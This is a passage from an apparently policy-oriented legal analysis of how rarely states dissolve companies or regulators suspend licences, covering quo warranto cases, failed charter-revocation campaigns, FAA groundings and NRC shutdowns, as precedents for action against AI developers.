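Courts mostly close small or fraudulent organizations. Wesley's survey of New York cases includes a seller of term papers, a disc jockey school and a company that claimed to treat physical ailments by hypnosis. A more recent example is a charity whose president sold donated vehicles for personal benefit (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison dissolves vehicle donation nonprofit for noncompliance*, 2026). In August, James sued to close another charity, Healing for Heroes (Post-Journal, *Shut Down Sought*, 2026).

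Kars-R-Us, a vehicle donation business, was much larger than the Minnesota charity. It raised more than $45 million for breast cancer screening, but only 0.28% of that paid for screening. Nineteen states and the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that restricted the company's future fundraising, banned its former president from fundraising for life and required a payment of $550,000, according to the *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026) from NASCO, the association of state charity regulators. As NASCO describes it, the settlement did not dissolve the company.

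One reason for the difference may be that small organizations often cannot pay a fine, while a rich company can nearly always offer a court some alternative to dissolution. In 1951 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of the White Circle League, a nonprofit that spread racist propaganda in Chicago. State law allowed a fine of up to $25,000 instead, but the league apparently had no money, so the judges concluded that only dissolution would stop it.

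Courts were also reluctant to dissolve useful businesses because closing them hurts their customers. New York's courts refused to dissolve one railroad that had run no trains for five days and another that had not built all of its promised track. In the second case, the state's railroad commissioners had decided that the public did not need the unbuilt track.

The pattern was weaker in the 1890s. After the North River ruling, Illinois took away the franchises of the Distilling and Cattle Feeding Company, the corporate successor to the whisky trust, in a contested case that ended in 1895. The North River ruling came shortly before Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in July 1890, and the Illinois ruling came about five years after. Wesley noted that many states used charter forfeiture against monopolies before they could rely on federal law.

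Since 1950, however, no US court seems to have dissolved a very large commercial company at a state's request and over the company's objection. The nearest example is Northern Leasing, or the International Workers Order if one counts a membership insurer. Both were far smaller than Alphabet or OpenAI. Judges may protect large companies, or attorneys general may rarely ask to dissolve them, and the cases don't show which.

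Consent is common, but it only partly explains these outcomes. Trump wanted to close his foundation anyway, and the cigarette makers gave up the Tobacco Institute to protect much more valuable businesses. Oliver, Northern Leasing and the White Circle League all fought closure and lost. A frontier developer would presumably fight too, because its charter, unlike the Tobacco Institute's, belongs to the profitable business itself.

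Two Texas cases may complicate this record. In 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, tried to revoke the charter of Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that has sheltered migrants in El Paso since 1976, and asked for an injunction to shut it down in the meantime. The trial judge refused both requests. *Paxton v. Annunciation House, Inc.* (Young, 2025) held that Paxton could file his case, but did not decide whether the charity had broken the law or should close. A Texas appeals court has since applied the ruling to another nonprofit, FIEL.

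The Texas Supreme Court had not discussed *quo warranto* for more than a century. Young found some historical support for the view that the drafters of the state's 1876 constitution expected attorneys general to use it routinely. If Texas judges adopt that view when they reach the merits, a company with a Texas charter, such as SpaceX, will face a greater risk from *quo warranto* than one chartered in Delaware.

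### A solvent insurer closed over what it might do

In nearly all of these cases, the harm had happened or was well under way before the state sued. The best counterexample is the International Workers Order, a New York society that sold life, accident and health insurance through about 1,600 local lodges.

In December 1950 New York's superintendent of insurance asked a court to liquidate the International Workers Order. Nobody disputed that it was solvent. It had about $100 million of life insurance in force, mostly in small policies, and more than 97% of its assets were in cash and government bonds. The superintendent argued that its leaders, who were Communists, might one day hand the members' money to the party or the Soviet Union.

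He could make this argument because the insurance statute allowed liquidation of an insurer whose condition made further business "hazardous to its policyholders, or to its creditors, or to the public". The statutes on ordinary corporations contain no similar provision.

Greenberg ordered the society's liquidation in *In re the People* after a hearing that took up most of eleven weeks. He reasoned that the officers answered to the party and might take the society's liquid assets, which are easy to misappropriate, if the United States and the communist world came into conflict. He called this hazard "potential if not otherwise". The superintendent also accused the society of crimes, and Greenberg held that liquidation did not have to wait for convictions, because by then it might be too late to act effectively. He considered replacing the leaders but thought the party's influence had spread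 too far through the society.

The state got some protection before the judgment. An early interim order stopped the society from taking new business and allowed it to carry on existing business only under joint supervision with the superintendent.

In *In re People* (1952), Van Voorhis upheld the decision for a unanimous appeals court. He admitted that nothing suggested the officers would steal for themselves, but believed they would steal for the party if ordered. His evidence was largely that other communist organizations had paid their American debts only when it suited them. Neither judge tried to estimate how probable the loss was. Greenberg wrote only that it was "not beyond the realm of reasonable probability", which is a very low standard for closing an insurer with 137,425 members.

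New York's highest court was more careful. In *Matter of People (Int'l Workers Order)* (1953), the Court of Appeals rejected the superintendent's broader reading of "hazardous" and held that the word covered only financial dangers. The judges agreed in one sentence that the society was financially hazardous, but relied much more on its nearly two decades of political work that its charter did not authorize, citing the North River case. They also noted an assurance that other insurers would cover every member on much the same terms, which must have made the order easier to uphold. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case that October by declining to hear it, in *International Workers Order, Inc. v. New York ex rel. Bohlinger* (1953).

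So the case is only a partial exception to the pattern. Although the feared loss had not occurred, the organisation had breached its charter, and the highest court might well have reached the same result on those breaches alone.

An older case that Greenberg relied on is a clearer exception. In the 1920s New York liquidated the Second Russian Insurance Company after the Soviet government nationalized its parent. By Greenberg's account, the American company was solvent, and the original judge accepted that its troubles were partly beyond its directors' control. Greenberg took the case to mean that outside events could justify liquidation if they made later insolvency likely. On that reading, the state could close a company preventively without proving misconduct. But the liquidation again depended on the insurance statute, and the parent company's assets were already gone.

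The International Workers Order case is a poor model. Publishers Weekly's review of *Red Scare in Court*, Arthur Sabin's history of the case, describes it as a McCarthy-era miscarriage of justice in which the state closed a financially healthy insurer because of its politics. When a court accepts a danger without estimating its probability, the prejudices of the day can easily determine how likely it seems. Because the state closed the society, nobody could find out whether its officers would ever have taken the money.

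### Closures that leave no judgment

Reported cases come mainly from defendants who had the money and the will to fight. An organization that closes after a threatening letter from the attorney general, or settles before a lawsuit, usually leaves no court opinion. Oliver Schools would probably not be a reported case either if the state had stopped once the classrooms were empty. NASCO warns that its annual report covers only a sample of what charity regulators did.

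A troubled company can also close through bankruptcy. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI to ask for protections for children and consumers in any sale of its business or assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). If Character.AI closes after such a sale, the company will not appear in any list of judicial dissolutions, even if pressure from the states contributed to its closure.

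Because of these gaps, the judgments understate how often state pressure ends an organization. It is much harder to say how far they understate it for large companies. Unreported settlements also include cases in which a company paid, changed its practices and carried on, and counting those would make closure look even rarer.

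## How often officials ask for dissolution, and why they usually do not

Nobody seems to keep a national count of the companies that states have closed for misconduct. The best partial count comes from a journalist's review of nearly 150 reported cases under New York's Executive Law 63(12), which lets the state's attorney general sue over repeated fraud or illegality. Condon (2024) reported the review in *If Trump’s real estate empire is ‘dissolved’ under New York anti-fraud law* in January 2024, while a New York judge was deciding what to do about the Trump Organization.

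### Closures under one New York statute

Condon and a news researcher spent weeks searching the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw for every business that a court had found liable and shut down, and for businesses that got a lesser punishment, according to the Associated Press, which published the review. They found a dozen closures in the nearly 70 years since the statute was passed in 1956. Closures made up about 8% of the reported cases and happened roughly once every six years.

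The 8% does not measure how often judges grant requests for closure, because attorneys general do not ask for closure in every fraud case and Condon does not report how often they did. Some cases never reach the databases because the parties settle or the state drops the case. A search limited to one statute would also miss any company that New York dissolved under its corporation law alone.

The attorney general can win under this statute without showing that anyone lost money. But in nearly every closure Condon found, customers or donors had lost money, and the court usually acted as a last resort to stop an ongoing fraud. The closed businesses included a phony psychologist's practice, a breast cancer charity that spent nearly all of its $9 million in donations on salaries and other expenses, and a mental health facility that looted $4 million of public funds while neglecting its patients.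 The one exception was a small company, closed in 1972, that wrote term papers for college students. The attorney general said the victim was "the integrity of the educational process".

Courts can refuse to dissolve a company even after someone has died. In 2011 the attorney general asked a judge to shut down a river rafting company after a customer drowned, and showed that the company had repeatedly used unlicensed guides or none at all. The judge instead ordered the owner to post a $50,000 bond and clean up the business. As of 2024 the same family was still running it under another name. This is the closest case in the review to a lawsuit over safety against an AI developer, since it involved physical danger, a broken licensing rule and a death.

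In 2001 another judge declined to appoint a receiver for a pornography site that had made millions of dollars in illegal credit card charges, although its owners had moved money overseas. The judge thought a preliminary injunction was enough. Prosecutors later said the Gambino crime family was running the business, and several of the site's operators went to prison.

Writers on charter revocation have mostly described its history and argued about its merits, without counting cases. Hall, in *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*, calls it "long underused and forgotten". A 2002 article in the Multinational Monitor found that courts had consistently recognized the power, but attorneys general had rarely chosen to use it against large corporations. It also found that none had raised the possibility during that year's corporate scandals.

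### What happened to convicted companies

Officials who hesitate to end a large company often have in mind Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that after plea talks broke down, federal prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents. A jury found it guilty in June 2002, and it had closed its US business by August. In 2005, when very little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, according to the Cato Institute.

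Corporate defense lawyers concluded from the Arthur Andersen case that the government should rarely, if ever, charge a company with a crime. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how repeating the story moved prosecutors away from convictions and toward deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company typically pays and promises reforms while the government holds off on the charges.

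Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the belief behind this change using law professor Brandon Garrett's public database of convicted organizations. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the numbers from a draft. Markoff found 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Eleven had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms. Four had failed, and Markoff did not attribute any of these failures to the conviction.

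This is good evidence that a conviction does not usually put a large company out of business. It is weaker evidence that prosecutors were wrong to worry, because they chose which companies to convict. If they gave deferred prosecution agreements to the companies they thought most fragile, the 51 convicted companies would be unusually likely to survive. Andersen would not have been in the sample, because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares.

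Markoff allows for exceptions where a conviction threatens a company's core business. Andersen was one, because it depended on auditing public companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept audits from a convicted firm. A frontier developer currently needs no comparable permission to sell access to a model. It might lose government contracts if convicted, but it could probably keep operating.

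A company may survive a conviction, but dissolution is meant to end it, so an attorney general considering dissolution has much more reason than a prosecutor to worry about employees and customers.

### Three attempts to close large companies

Activists have tried several times to have a large company's charter revoked. Three attempts are fairly well documented, and none of them closed the company.

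#### Unocal

On September 10, 1998, a coalition of 30 organizations and individuals asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to seek revocation of the oil company Unocal's charter. Their 127-page petition alleged, in ten counts, decades of environmental destruction, hundreds of workplace safety violations, deception of courts and shareholders, and complicity in human rights abuses abroad, including forced labor on a pipeline in Burma.

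Lungren's office soon replied in four sentences, declining to act "at this time" and giving no reasons. It invited the coalition to go to court itself as a relator, a private party who sues in the state's name. The coalition refused, partly because it could not afford to litigate against Unocal. This is the petitioners' own account, from a press release and letter reposted to a mailing list in *Burma Out!! The Morgan Guaranty & Trust connection* (edmays, 1999).

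The letter also cited California's code, under which the attorney general "must bring the action" whenever he has reason to believe that someone is unlawfully exercising corporate power. Minnesota's statute similarly requires action in "every case of public interest", according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. These duties are weaker than they look because the attorney general decides whether there is reason to believe a violation has occurred.

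The coalition filed again in April 1999, after Bill Lockyer had replaced Lungren. Lockyer also refused, but he gave his reasons to a crowd of protesters on a Los Angeles sidewalk. CorpWatch's *CA Attorney General Refuses to Revoke Unocal's Charter* reports that he said his office could not investigate human rights offenses abroad, and that he had no client in the matter because he represented state agencies. One protester answered that the people of California were his client. When another tried to ask how badly a corporation would have to behave before it lost its charter, Lockyer said he was not there to listen to a speech and left. He later acknowledged in private to students that his office had the power and might consider using it in a proper case.

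Neither of Lockyer's reasons concerns the public-harm threshold. His reason about capacity would apply to AI with some force, because few attorneys general employ people who could evaluate a frontier model.

#### The tobacco companies in Alabama

Alabama law lets "any person" start an action to end a corporation, and the state's supreme court held in 1942 that a private person bringing a *quo warranto* case (a relator) did not need the attorney general's approval. On May 27, 1998, William Wynn, a state judge acting as a relator, sued five tobacco companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. He alleged that they had broken many Alabama laws in selling cigarettes, and asked the court to revoke their charters.

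The companies moved the case to federal court within a month. Wynn then narrowed his request to their certificates of authority to do business in Alabama, so even a complete victory would have left them free to sell everywhere else. In *Wynn v. Philip Morris, Inc* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ruled in April that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court. The judge wrote that Wynn stood to gain nothing except the pleasure of beating a cigarette company.

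The parties spent eleven months arguing about which court should hear the case. Philip Morris still sells cigarettes in Alabama, so the suit evidently did not stop it. The state's attorney general, Bill Pryor, was also unlikely to support the suit. In *Novel Government Lawsuits Against Industries*, Pryor (1999) repeated an earlier warning that other states' suits against the tobacco industry threatened the whole business community.

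#### Massey Energy

The request to dissolve Massey Energy, a coal company, had the strongest factual basis. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An independent panel appointed by the state's governor blamed the company's failure to meet basic standards for ventilation and coal dust control.

On June 8, 2011, two advocacy groups asked Delaware's attorney general, Beau Biden, to investigate whether to revoke Massey's charter under section 284. Free Speech For People's *Request to Investigate Revocation of Massey Energy Company Corporate Charters* (2011) reports 62,923 citations against the company in one ten-year period. A Massey subsidiary had pleaded guilty to ten criminal violations, including a willful violation causing death, over an earlier mine fire and paid a $2.5 million fine. In 2008 Massey also paid a $20 million civil penalty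 for water pollution. Federal officials described it as the largest civil penalty in the Environmental Protection Agency's history.

Biden said he would review the matter, according to the Rainforest Action Network. By late August, lawyers had told Weinberger that the campaign faced steep challenges (*Massey 'Death Penalty' Push Faces Long Odds*, 2011). In September the groups delivered a petition that they said had 35,000 signatures (Quinones, 2011). On December 6 Massey's new owner, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed with the Department of Justice to make payments and safety investments worth $209 million. The next day, the groups again asked Biden to begin a case (Appalachian Voices, *Public Interest Groups Renew Call to Revoke Massey Energy's Corporate Charter*, 2011). He does not seem to have published a decision.

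If Biden had sued, he would have had a respectable argument that Massey had harmed the public. Twenty-nine people had died, a harm that a settlement between the parties could not undo, and Massey had broken the law for years despite fines. His case would have been weakest on whether the abuse was continuing under new owners and whether the $209 million agreement made dissolution unnecessary.

Dissolving Massey would also have achieved little. Alpha had bought the company a week before the groups wrote their letter and was its only stockholder, so whatever remained after Massey's debts were paid, including the mines, would presumably have gone to Alpha. An attorney general could face the same problem if an AI developer sold itself to a larger company during an investigation.

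Massey also did almost no business in Delaware, so the only attorney general who could ask for its dissolution answered to voters it had barely affected. Delaware also earns a good deal of money from granting charters. Most frontier developers with Delaware charters have their main offices elsewhere too.

### Why closures are rare

The list of closures may be short because judges refuse to dissolve large companies, because officials do not ask them to, or because fines and injunctions solve the problem without dissolution. The cases reported so far only partly distinguish between these explanations.

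The rafting decision and the National Rifle Association ruling both suggest that judges are reluctant to order dissolution. Finding out how far the courts are responsible would require a list of every complaint in which a state asked for dissolution, with the size of the company and the outcome. Even that list would be hard to interpret, because attorneys general choose which cases to bring. If they ask for dissolution only when they are nearly certain to win, even strict judges will grant most requests.

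The best evidence of why attorneys general do not ask for dissolution would be their files. A memo showing that officials declined to sue Massey because the state would probably lose would suggest that the courts deter such requests, whereas a memo citing campaign donors or the state budget would not. The observers cited in the Multinational Monitor blame corporate influence over state governments and the severity of the penalty.

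Comparing states would also help. If officials' reluctance is the main obstacle, people should try to close large companies more often in states such as Alabama, where a private person can sue without permission, than in Delaware. If they do not, the cost of suing is probably a large part of the explanation, as it was for the Unocal petitioners.

Whether remedies short of dissolution are enough depends on what companies do afterwards. Massey paid large penalties before the Upper Big Branch explosion, and Northern Leasing was under a court order not to commit fraud when New York sued it again. Both cases became well known because the remedies failed, so they do not show how often such remedies fail. A fair test would follow every company that received a fine or an injunction and count how many reoffended. Markoff believes that deferred prosecution agreements have "spectacularly failed" to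 prevent repeat offending, though his study examined whether companies survive conviction and was not designed to measure reoffending.

For large companies, the evidence best supports the explanation that officials are reluctant to ask for dissolution. States have hardly ever asked since 1950, so judges have had very few chances to refuse. The other two explanations probably contribute to officials' reluctance. A settlement like Alpha's brings in money, pays for safety measures and carries no risk of losing in court, so it is an easy choice for an attorney general even when dissolution might be legally available.

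This makes the future somewhat less predictable than the record suggests. A single determined attorney general can start a case, and a new one can reverse a predecessor's policy on the first day in office, while the courts' test would change much more slowly.

### Proposals to revive the power

Several legal scholars think dissolution is a useful tool that states gave up. Their strongest argument concerns repeat offenders. A large company can treat fines as a cost of doing business and cannot be imprisoned, so one that keeps breaking the law may never face a penalty that deters it.

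Noonan (2012), in *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty*, adds that the wrong government holds the power to revoke charters, because the federal government does most corporate regulation. Noonan proposes that Congress authorize federal courts to revoke the charters of corporations repeatedly convicted of certain crimes. This would deal with the Massey problem, because the decision would no longer depend on an official in a state where the company barely operates. Ramirez, in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, also argues for a corporate death penalty, comparing corporations to the machines in *The Terminator*.

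More recently, Hall has argued that the end of *Chevron* deference could lead to broader use of *quo warranto*. *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* (2024), required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Quo warranto* belongs to the states and doesn't depend on how a federal agency reads its powers. That could matter for AI if Congress passes a vague safety law and courts then read the regulator's authority narrowly.

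One objection to dissolution is that it hurts employees and customers who did nothing wrong, as Andersen's collapse did. Supporters can answer that a court may sell the business as a going concern, but the Cato Institute objects that advocates often do not say what would happen to the assets. If a successor takes over the same brands and facilities, it is unclear what revoking the charter has accomplished. If the state keeps the assets, it is confiscating them, which advocates need to defend separately.

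The objection about assets seems right, and it matters especially for AI because a buyer could keep running the model. Noonan's proposal would also be of limited use to anyone who wants to act before serious harm occurs, because a court could revoke a company's charter only after several convictions, each requiring a completed crime and a prosecution. The threat of losing the charter might still deter misconduct, but probably not much until a court had revoked a large company's charter.

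### A rough base rate

Even if no court has forcibly dissolved a very large company since 1950, a rough calculation is possible, though the inputs here are illustrative.

If every large company has the same chance, *p*, of dissolution in any year, and each company-year is independent, the chance of seeing no dissolutions in *n* company-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher value would make it smaller. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

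With 500 large companies over 75 years, *n* is 37,500 and the bound is 0.008% a year. Six AI developers over five years make 30 company-years, so the chance that a court dissolves at least one of them would be at most about 0.24%, or 1 in 400.

Missing cases would not change the bound much. One forgotten dissolution would raise it to about 0.38%, and the choice of comparison group affects it far more than that.

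| Comparison group (all numbers illustrative) | Trials with no dissolution | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All large companies | 37,500 company-years | 0.008% per company-year |
| Large companies caught in grave misconduct | 100 companies | 3% per company |
| Large companies that a state asked a court to dissolve | 3 requests | 63% per request |

The last row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* does not work for such a small number. That row shows that we can learn almost nothing from the record about what a judge would do if a state did ask for dissolution. The figure in the first row is tiny mostly because anyone seldom asks, and because a typical large company seldom does anything that would justify asking.

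AI developers may well differ from that typical company. If one of them caused a disaster or repeatedly defied a regulator, the second or third row would be the better place to start. A single catastrophe could also turn officials against the whole industry, so the companies' risks are not independent. But governments and businesses increasingly rely on these developers, which would make a judge more reluctant to close one. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and 0.24% should not be quoted as a forecast.

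The calculation also leaves out every way of stopping a company other than dissolution. Arthur Andersen closed because it could no longer do the audits it depended on, not because a court dissolved it. The June order against Anthropic's models did not affect the company's charter either.

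## How regulators in other industries suspend or revoke licences

In aviation, nuclear power, medicines and banking, officials can stop a licensed activity without going to court, usually before the company gets a hearing. They have sometimes done so before anyone was hurt, but less often than their powers allow. Dissolution may be the wrong comparison for suspending an AI model, since it ends a company and needs a court.

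| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Hearing first? | How often | Largest company affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency revocation of an airline's certificate | Safety requires immediate action | Federal Aviation Administration | No | 52 small carriers, January 1987 to May 1991 | No major airline in that period |
| Suspension of an aircraft design (DC-10, 1979) | Design may not meet safety standards | Federal Aviation Administration | No | Rare | McDonnell Douglas |
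| Grounding of an aircraft model (737 MAX, 2019) | Emergency related to air safety | Federal Aviation Administration | No | Rare | Boeing |
| Reactor shutdown (Peach Bottom, 1987) | Public health or safety requires it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | Rare | Philadelphia Electric, in this case |
| Suspension of a drug's approval | "Imminent hazard to the public health" | The health secretary, personally | No | Apparently once, in 1977 | Ciba-Geigy |
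| Closure of a failing bank | Very low capital, or inability to pay depositors | Bank regulators | No | About 500 banks failed, 2008–2014 | Washington Mutual |
| Termination of a national bank's charter for money laundering | Criminal conviction | Comptroller of the Currency | Yes | No large bank, apparently | None |

### Small airlines lose their certificates

A US airline needs an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most revocations do not take effect while the airline appeals, but emergency revocations do, as federal appeals judge Boochever noted in a case about the company Go Leasing. The airline can contest an emergency order only after it takes effect, by appealing to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. Under the rules in 1991, the NTSB had to schedule a hearing within a week, and the case had to end within 60 days.

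GAO's *Emergency Revocation Orders of Air Carrier Certificates* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, covers 52 emergency revocations between January 1987 and May 1991. All involved commuter airlines or air taxis, and two-thirds of these carriers had eight or fewer aircraft. The most common violations were flying without FAA approval, flying unairworthy aircraft and falsifying records.

The FAA usually found the violations without a crash. Inspections uncovered them in 24 cases, tips from employees, competitors or customers in 19, and accident investigations in nine. This is good evidence that a licensing agency can act before a disaster. In a more recent example, StarFlite Aviation, a Houston charter company, lost its certificate in February. The FAA (2026) alleged that managers had faked training records for at least 10 pilots and used unqualified pilots on at least 170 flights, but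 did not allege that anyone had been hurt.

In all of these cases the FAA was still responding to violations it believed had already happened, as a court does under the 1890 dissolution test. But the FAA has to show only that a training record was forged, not that the forgery also harmed or menaced the public, because the rule that pilots must pass their checks already reflects a judgment about danger.

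The FAA's emergency orders were also usually slower than their name suggests. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) examined 3,742 emergency orders from cases closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. In half of them, the FAA took at least 132 days to issue the order after learning of the violation, and the pilot or company could keep operating in the meantime. The FAA issued only 4% of the orders within 10 days. FAA officials told GAO that complex cases, especially those involving falsified records, took longer to investigate. An AI developer could release a new model, and perhaps retire the old one, in 132 days.

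Most of these orders were against individual pilots and mechanics, and 118 were against operators, a category that includes airports as well as airlines. Even if all 118 had been against air carriers or air taxis, which numbered about 3,000 in 1996, the rate would have been only about 0.5% a year. That is still far higher than the rate at which states dissolve companies for misconduct.

The FAA dropped fewer than 5% of the cases it began with an emergency order, which suggests that it rarely acts without evidence. But this rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the review was not very rigorous. After Congress let certificate holders ask for a stay, judges had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true, and none of the first 24 airmen who appealed won a stay, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*. Companies sometimes do better at a full hearing. In the Go Leasing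 case, the judge replaced the revocation with a ten-month suspension.

Revocation did not always keep the people responsible out of the industry. Nine owners or key managers from the 52 cases in the earlier GAO review stayed in the industry or returned to it in similar jobs. Three bought the assets of other carriers, and the FAA did not know about two of these purchases until it found serious violations at those carriers too. An AI regulator that licensed companies without tracking who bought them would have the same problem.

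The closest case to the closure of a large airline was ValuJet. It stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA, about five weeks after one of its aircraft crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. It was flying again by the end of September.

### Grounding the DC-10 and the 737 MAX

The FAA also approves aircraft designs, and it can withdraw that approval from every aircraft of a type at once.

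On May 25, 1979, a DC-10 crashed just after taking off from Chicago, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA responded in steps, first ordering inspections of the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, and then widening them twice in the next week or so. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, grounded only the aircraft that had undergone a suspect maintenance procedure using a forklift, while a passengers' association asked a court to make him ground all DC-10s.

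On June 6, after inspectors had found more cracks, Bond suspended the design's type certificate. In his emergency order, reproduced by the NTSB (1979), he stated that he had "reason to believe" that the DC-10 "may not" meet the certification standards. The suspension would last until the FAA found that it did. He did not have to show that another DC-10 was likely to crash, or even that the design was definitely defective.

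The FAA's order grounding the DC-10 kept 138 aircraft at eight US airlines out of the air for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. In July a judge ruled that the FAA should lift the order within 48 hours unless an appeal succeeded, but The Press' *Blow to DC10 hopes* (1979) quoted an FAA lawyer as saying that a second order would keep the aircraft grounded anyway. The FAA let them fly again on July 13, on condition that airlines inspected the pylons before the next flight and repeated some of the checks every 100 flying hours.

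The FAA had also banned foreign airlines' DC-10s from US airspace, and those airlines sued. A federal appeals court held in *British Caledonian Airways Limited* that the ban was illegal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*, the court found that an international agreement did not let a country exclude particular foreign aircraft because it doubted their airworthiness. The ban had ended long before the ruling, so the FAA had already got the result it wanted. When a court rules after a short emergency order has expired, the ruling may discourage similar orders but can do little else for the affected company.

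The Boeing 737 MAX is a less encouraging precedent for acting early. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and the FAA let the model keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing another 157. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that the FAA then reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe while regulators in dozens of other countries grounded it. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

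The statute lets the FAA administrator issue an immediately effective order when an air safety emergency requires one. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's grounding order, relied on wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the two crashes. The acting administrator issued the order without knowing what had caused either crash, because he thought a shared cause was possible and needed investigation.

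So the law probably allowed the FAA to act after the first crash, or at least did not require nearly as much certainty as officials seemed to want. The main obstacle was the agency's own judgment about the risk.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted until November 2020, when the FAA finished a 20-month review of the automated flight control system. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines still had to fix each existing aircraft, train their pilots and complete maintenance work before carrying passengers. Boeing remained free to sell its other models.

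The FAA has acted earlier in other cases. In 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires that had killed nobody. In November 2025, after a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed in Louisville, it grounded the MD-11 and the related MD-10 and DC-10. Airways' *FAA Grounds MD-11, DC-10, MD-10* (2025) quotes the agency's reason, that the same unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in aircraft of the same design. An accident to one model can therefore justify grounding related models that have not had one.

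### A reactor shut down because its operators were asleep

The shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is probably the clearest case of a regulator acting before harm occurred. On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours.

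The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that staff at a nuclear plant had slept or been inattentive from time to time for at least five months, and that managers either knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, and that another time several were found around a computer playing video games. Nobody had been hurt, and the NRC did not have to estimate the chance of a meltdown, because the operators had a duty to be alert and had breached it by sleeping.

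The NRC could have acted sooner. According to an NRC document on the case, one of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep at the controls in June 1985.

The order required the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to produce a detailed plan for complying with the rules before it could ask to restart. One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until that December, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1988) proposed a penalty of $1.25 million, then the largest in the agency's history. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, or about 200 times the proposed penalty, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant.

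### The reactor that the NRC did not shut down

At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, the NRC had a similar power and decided not to use it.

In 2001 engineers at another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect for cracks by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting a reactor required shutting it down. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

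When workers finally inspected the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through six inches of steel. Only a bulging lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

The evidence before the decision was fairly strong. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that all six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracks and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably did too. In September 2001 NRC staff had concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. The NRC's risk estimate, which GAO's consultants considered flawed and too low, still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

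The NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for breaking the no-leak rule, but it could not get that proof while the reactor was running. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, so staff used guidance on amending licences instead.

The NRC's own inspector general reached a similar view, finding that the agency had adopted an "unreasonably high burden" of proof. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this criticism as "Monday-morning quarterbacking" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the draft order did not depend on absolute proof, that the staff had predicted the cracks correctly, and that nobody at the agency knew about the hole.

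Meserve is right that the staff should not be judged by a hole they didn't know about. But they had agreed to postpone the inspection that revealed it, and a regulator deciding whether to order an inspection can hardly know everything it will find. An AI regulator could easily be in the same position if the best evidence about a model's dangers came from tests that only the developer could run.

### Estimating deaths from a diabetes drug

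A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Withdrawing the approval normally requires notice and a hearing, which can take months. Under the text published in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the secretary responsible for health can suspend an approval immediately if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health" and offer an expedited hearing afterwards, but cannot delegate the decision.

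In July 1977, Joseph Califano became the first secretary to use this power, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. Seven doctors and six patients who wanted to keep using phenformin sued.

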